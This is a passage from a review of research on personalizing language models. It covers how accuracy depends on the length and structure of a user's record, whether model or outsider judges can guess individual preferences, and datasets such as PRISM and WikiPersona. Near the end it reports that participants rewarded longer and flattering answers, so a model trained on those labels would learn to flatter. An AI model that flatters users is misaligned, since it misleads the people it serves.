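Facebook posts seem to be a less efficient source than ratings. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 growing portions of the six longest collections of posts in their dataset and tracked its error on each personality trait. More text sometimes reduced the error, sometimes increased it and often made little difference. The other three models, tested only on the longest collection, were more erratic, and Gemma's output became unusable beyond about 3,500 words.

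Six people are too few to establish an average trend, and these models were old by late 2026. Following one person's error can also be misleading. If the person's true score is close to the model's default guess, the error starts near zero and more text can hardly reduce it, even if the model is learning from every post.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that more detail can make simulated people more alike. They invented personas with only an age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. A language model answered the same questions as each persona, and the researchers turned its internal activity while answering into a list of numbers. In one large Qwen model, the average distance between two personas' lists fell from 14.38 with age and gender alone to 5.90 with all five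 attributes.

The number of attributes seems to matter more than the number of words. When the researchers described the same attributes in about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) and in more than 2,000, the average distances were similar, at 14.57 and 15.39.

But smaller distances need not mean worse predictions. In the interview study, personas based only on demographics overstated the link between people's attitudes and their ideology, and personas based on interviews overstated it less. A model given only a persona's age and gender has little to go on except stereotypes, so more details might shrink exaggerated differences toward their real size. The invented personas have no real counterparts, so nobody can check whether this happened.

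Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared predictions with real outcomes. Groups of personas predicted whether marketing emails would get many clicks. Those with only an age and a gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed profiles of typical customers. This counts against the assumption that more description always helps, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model learns more about one real user. The detailed profiles described different imaginary people instead of adding information about the same ones, and the task was to predict a crowd's behavior.

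### Why the curves differ

A record helps most when it covers the subject of the question. Ahn and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average answer to each question from everyone's answers, which leaves the individual variation, or how far each person is above or below the average. They then separated people's general tendency to give high or low answers from differences specific to a question. The twins captured question-specific differences worth 13.4% of the individual variation on ten policy questions in Twin-2K-500, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. People's question-specific differences were about equally stable in both sets, so there was plenty to predict in each.

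The same study helps explain why one rating can be nearly as good as seven. The participants answered these questions twice, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much of the individual variation was noise:

| Part of the individual variation | Share |
|---|---|
| General tendency to give high or low answers | 6.4% |
| Stable differences specific to a question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

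A model can pick up a person's general tendency from very few answers. To predict what is specific to each question, it needs information about each new topic, which requires a much longer or better-targeted record. General tendencies probably matter more when every question asks for the same kind of rating, as in the study of smokers, so most of the available gain in accuracy can come from the first few answers.

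Noise limits the accuracy any curve can reach, but a curve can level off well below that limit. With the full records from Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the language model explained 4.44% of the individual variation, while a conventional model trained on other participants' answers explained 9.00% from the same records. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has stopped using additional information in the record, even though there is more to learn about the person.

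The same data can show a small or large benefit from knowing more about a person, depending on the measure. In those 19 studies, full records barely improved accuracy over demographics alone. But the share of individual variation explained rose from 0.10% without personal information to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with full records, about twice the share with demographics alone. The share fell to almost zero when Ahn and colleagues assigned each participant's predictions to somebody else, so the predictions captured information specific to each person.

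The organization of a person's record can affect accuracy, as can its length. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rewrote the survey records of 100 Twin-2K-500 participants as profiles with sections on who the person is, how they make decisions, and what they value. Two small OpenAI models were 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points more accurate with these profiles than with the raw survey transcripts. Neither removing the headings nor letting the profile writer speculate more freely made a detectable difference.

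Most of the gain came from the part about what the person values. Adding it to the other two parts raised accuracy by 3.40 and 2.60 points when predicting whether someone would buy a product at a given price. That part drew on the person's budget and earlier statements about prices, so relevance again explains the gain. But adding it lowered accuracy by 7.35 and 11.40 points on a sunk-cost task, which tests whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it.

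The pricing study supplied a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only one of the two models still did significantly better with the profiles than with the transcripts. In the German study, raw answers had given more accurate results than summaries, possibly because many of the questions asked for exact facts, which are easily lost in a summary. The best format for a record may therefore depend on what the tester asks.

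### Public figures on the flat part of the curve

The German averages suggest that a model that already has 584 answers gains little accuracy from another 182. A senator's votes, interviews and speeches contain far more than 766 statements, most of them about politics, so doubling or halving her record would probably have little effect on the score for political questions.

A test on such people can therefore miss how quickly a method learns, which is the difference that matters most to ordinary users. As an invented example, suppose two methods follow the formula used above and both start at 60%. The faster one can gain at most 12 points and gets half of that from five answers. The slower one can gain up to 12.5 points but needs 60 answers to get half of that.

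| Answers known | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| 1,000 | 71.9% | 71.8% |

The two methods would appear equally accurate for a senator with 1,000 recorded positions, but the quick method would be five points more accurate for a user with only five recorded positions.

Testers could try to correct for a senator's long record by giving the model only five of her positions. But the model may already know the others from its training data, so its accuracy may hardly drop when the file shrinks from 1,000 positions to five. A tester who overlooked this leakage would conclude that five answers are enough for anyone. A long record can also contain little about the subject being tested. After seeing 1,000 of the senator's votes on bills, a model may still have almost no relevant information when she asks for a recipe.

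### Short records and the people who leave them

Even a perfect curve for ordinary people would not fully show how a model performs for those who leave little behind. The German curve compares 500 people with themselves, using more or fewer of their answers. All of them had sat through long interviews, including the people whose records the researchers cut to 38 answers. The gap between people with long records and people with short ones has two parts:

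$$S_{\text{long, full}} - S_{\text{short}} = \left(S_{\text{long, full}} - S_{\text{long, cut}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{long, cut}} - S_{\text{short}}\right)$$

S is the average score. The first bracket is the effect of cutting long records to the length of the short ones, and the second is the difference between the two groups when their records are equally long. Suppose panel members score 0.74 with their full records and 0.70 when the tester cuts those records to five answers, while people who only ever gave five answers score 0.66. The curve would then account for only half of the 0.08 gap.

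Experiments that shorten records measure only the first bracket. The second could be positive, because people who patiently answer hundreds of questions may also answer more consistently. It could be negative if people who volunteer little about themselves tend to have common tastes that a model can guess. An average curve also hides differences between individuals. In WikiPersona, Donald Trump's add-on needed more than three times as many examples as Halle Berry's.

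Removing parts of a record at random, as Park and colleagues did with their interviews, also leaves a more varied record than a user who says little might create. Real users choose what they tell a chatbot, and some may ask it about only one subject.

To measure the second bracket, a tester would need people whose records are short to begin with and who are willing to answer the test questions. The tester could then shorten other people's records to the same length and the same few subjects, perhaps keeping only what they said about cars. If accuracy were about the same for both groups, the curve from long records would be a reasonable guide to people with short ones.

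## Checking labels against people's own judgements

The labels in WikiPersona are GPT-4's guesses about other people's preferences. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls this third-person judgment. In first-person judgment, the people who will use the answers say which ones they prefer. Several studies have collected both kinds of label for the same choices, so we can see how often the guesses are right.

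### Public statements and private preferences

A guess based on public information can be wrong even if the guesser has read all of it. A senator may take a position in a speech to win a primary, and an aide may have written the speech. The public record can also be out of date, as it was when it still described Ellen DeGeneres as vegan after she had stopped being one. It also rarely covers everyday requests. Bernie Sanders has spoken about health insurance for decades, but a model can't infer from that whether he would like a recipe with or without an introduction.

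Even sincere private statements may not predict people's choices well. For PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in AI answers. After each conversation, they rated how well their favorite answer had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the initial ones, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. This may be partly because nearly everyone wanted factual answers, which left little variation to correlate with the later ratings.

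### How often outsiders guess correctly

Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a real person and two possible answers, and asked which one the person had chosen. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, 63.5% on American opinion surveys, and 59.1% on responses to upsetting news articles. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For 300 of the survey questions, three crowd workers also read the same description and guessed the person's answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports a similar problem when outsiders labeled the emotions in people's posts. Their agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Neither the human outsiders nor language models did well, though the models did better on most emotions.

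This matters for WikiPersona's 78% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, because both were outsiders. Let s be the share of their agreements in which the shared guess is right, and d the share of their disagreements in which GPT-4 is right. Then

$$\text{GPT-4's accuracy} = 0.78\,s + 0.22\,d$$

Suppose GPT-4 is right in half of the disagreements. Its accuracy is then 89% if every shared guess is right, but 66% if only 70% of them are. We can't tell from the agreement rate which figure is closer to its true accuracy.

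Tang and colleagues expected GPT-4's labels to be at least as good as an ordinary outsider's because so much information about the people in the dataset is public. That is plausible for Sanders's politics. Dong and colleagues' judges had only a short profile, so their results may underestimate how well a model can guess a famous person's judgements, though extra documentation helps only if it is relevant to the question.

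### Letting the judge abstain

Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its certainty from 1 to 100, so that a tester could discard the guesses below 80.

| | Certainty of 80 or more | Lower certainty |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 108 of 120 right (90%) | 612 of 871 right (70%) |
| Opinion surveys | 385 of 480 right (80%) | 1,526 of 2,535 right (60%) |

Abstaining made the remaining labels much more accurate but left only 12% of the PRISM choices and 16% of the survey questions. A tester who kept only these would add another selection bias, towards choices that are easy to guess.

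Many of the easy choices in PRISM have little to do with the individual. When GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, 81 of its 92 confident guesses were still right, and its overall accuracy was 72.7%, the same as with the full profile. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two answers was often much better than the other. On the survey questions, where no answer is better in this way, giving GPT-4 only the person's religion instead of the full profile cut its confident guesses from 480 to 10 and its overall accuracy from 63% to 59%.

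Offering the models a "tie" option worked less well than asking how certain they were, because they rarely chose it. Model judges can also miss obvious mismatches. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges given a profile of each participant's listening history caught only 66% of the episodes that clearly clashed with the participant's tastes.

### The people and ratings in PRISM

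PRISM is the main public source of first-person labels for chatbot answers. *PEARL* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset that combines lasting user IDs, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several answers to each question.

PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. The researchers recruited them through Prolific in late 2023. Britain and the United States each had a sample of about 300 people, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and 33 other countries had smaller studies. Everyone spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. But participants did not have to be famous to take part, and they chose the questions themselves.

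Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. In each one, they wrote an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two more answers at every turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

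Tang and colleagues built WikiPersona partly because they considered this too little data per person for training. *Drift* (2025) makes a similar complaint and adds that a participant's written profile may not match the preferences in their ratings.

Two PRISM participants also rarely rated the same answers, because they wrote their own questions, and more data wouldn't fix this. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needed overlapping ratings, so it replaced the participants' labels with choices GPT-4o made while playing them. A result "on PRISM" can therefore rest on a model's guesses, as in WikiPersona.

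### What personalization added on PRISM

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, removed the easy choices. They kept questions that seemed open to personalization and pairs of answers on which five model judges disagreed. These are some of the scores on PRISM for the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Accuracy |
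|---|---|
| Judge without information about the person | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | 53.9% |
| Judge with examples of the person's past choices | 57.8% |
| Model trained on many participants' choices, no personalization | 63.5% |

The person's own choices helped a little, but demographics didn't help. The best results came from a model that learned what participants in general liked, and adding personal descriptions to it made no clear difference. The comparison puts model judges at a disadvantage because Ryan and colleagues selected pairs that such judges disagreed on.

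In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the participants themselves. Two years after the first study, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. Another was trained the same way but also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's ratings. The third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model.

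After the first answer, participants chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the one with a written description 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, training on the individual raised scores by only about 1.5 points more than training on everyone. The written descriptions probably did badly in part because they led to shorter answers. The models were small, so the result doesn't establish how well leading chatbots use such descriptions.

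One would expect a small gain if people mostly like the same answers to the questions they actually ask. However, the pooled model may already have adapted to individuals somewhat, since different people bring up different subjects.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. The table shows how often each method picked the participant's favorite of the four models.

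| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Always naming the most popular model (estimate) | 33% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% |

The estimate comes from the odds that Kirk and colleagues report for each model being ranked first. By this measure, GPT-4o learned nothing useful about the individual from its own conversations. Yet its rankings, averaged over everyone, correlated almost perfectly with the human rankings (0.98 to 0.99).

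GPT-4o's choices also depended heavily on the order of the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in last position best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. People favoured the last position, but only slightly.

### Judges that have seen a person's earlier decisions

A judge might do better with examples of how the person decides and why. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators who made 4,200 choices between chatbot answers, with the option to stay neutral. Afterwards they watched recordings of themselves at work and explained their decisions aloud.

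In the best setting, the model saw eight of a person's earlier choices with these explanations. It then matched 58.1% of their new choices about which answer was less harmful and 55.8% about which was more helpful, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% without examples. Across all settings, examples from the right person beat examples from other people by 2.8 and 4.4 points, so the model did pick up something specific to the person. But on average it did no better than always predicting that person's most frequent choice.

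The annotator disagreed with the majority on about a fifth of the choices, and the model was right on 36% to 37% of these. He et al. count this as evidence of individual knowledge because a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong in these cases. However, random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time.

People who often disagreed with others were harder to predict, which fits the results from the Dutch survey panel. Annotators used the neutral option for 44% of the choices about harm and 31% of those about helpfulness. WikiPersona always records one answer as preferred, so it can't represent a person who has no preference.

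*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with users of a working tool that reads research papers a scientist has picked, infers the scientist's interests, and writes literature reports to suit them. In 90-minute sessions, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of the tool's outputs. The rest had problems that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated the person's expertise. Four model judges tried to predict which outputs users had disliked, and none did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

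Few studies check labels against people's own judgements. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalization at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, ran studies with real users, while 17 used models as judges.

### What people ask and disclose

Donated chat histories show what ordinary users want from an assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was personal in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. People asked about health and religion, asked for translations, and looked for ways to earn money online. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support.

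Some of these subjects, such as religion, also appear in WikiPersona, but its shared questions are meant to divide people, and many of the real requests are not. For example, someone worried about a lump wants to know whether to see a doctor. A translation has to be correct and perhaps suitably polite, and knowing whether the user is a libertarian won't improve it.

The questions a model invents for a person also differ from the ones the person would ask. When GPT-4o played the PRISM participants, it repeatedly produced questions about general debates such as universal basic income and remote work. The real participants, given the same instructions, raised abortion, immigration to Britain, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news. They also wrote less polished messages and volunteered less about themselves.

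Still, ordinary users disclose a lot. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.2 million messages to ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found it in 22% of conversation turns, and in more than half of turns about job searches and drafting emails. In the four-country study, the share of conversations that attach a personal disclosure to a request grew over three years to a fifth or more.

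The donors in that study also averaged about 160 conversations each. They may be heavier users than most people, but some ordinary records are evidently much longer than the retired mechanic's handful of questions. It is less certain that the longer records help. A cover letter contains personal data such as a name and work history, but it doesn't show how its writer likes a medical question answered.

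### Unstable choices and private data

People don't always give the same label twice, although Dong and colleagues regard first-person labels as always accurate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

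This instability limits the score a perfect model could get. Suppose each choice matches the person's stable preference with probability p, independently each time, and ignore ties. Then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.8$$

A model that predicted every stable preference correctly would still match a single recorded choice only 80% of the time. This limit is estimated from so few comparisons that the true figure could easily be 70% or 88%. In either case, a judge that is right 63% of the time is closer to the limit than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

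What people say they want from an AI seems steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the instructions for an ideal AI that the participants had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But nearly half of the participants edited the text, and agreeing with your own words is easier than repeating a choice from memory.

A stable choice also isn't always a good guide to what serves the person. In the same study, each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds of participants choosing it by 1.57. Participants also gave higher ratings to models that flattered them. A model trained on these labels would learn to write longer answers and to flatter people.

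Testers can reduce the noise by keeping only strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does. *PEARL* keeps only the 18.5% of PRISM interactions that have four answers and a gap of more than 30 points between the best and worst ratings. The labels that are kept are probably more reliable, but a method that does well on them may add little on the many requests where the user has no strong preference.

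Private data are also hard to share. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, comes from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that the public version hides users' internet addresses and omits personal details that software detected. This protects people but also removes some of the information a model would use to adapt to them. The dataset also has no stable user IDs to link one person's conversations. The donors' conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan will be available only to academic researchers, under controlled access.

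*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) uses invented users instead of real ones, partly for privacy, and concedes that they may not capture how people behave. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that tests with invented users and model judges may overestimate what systems can do. Readers can't look up a PRISM participant's preferences as they might a public figure's, but researchers can go back and ask the participant, as Kirk and colleagues did.
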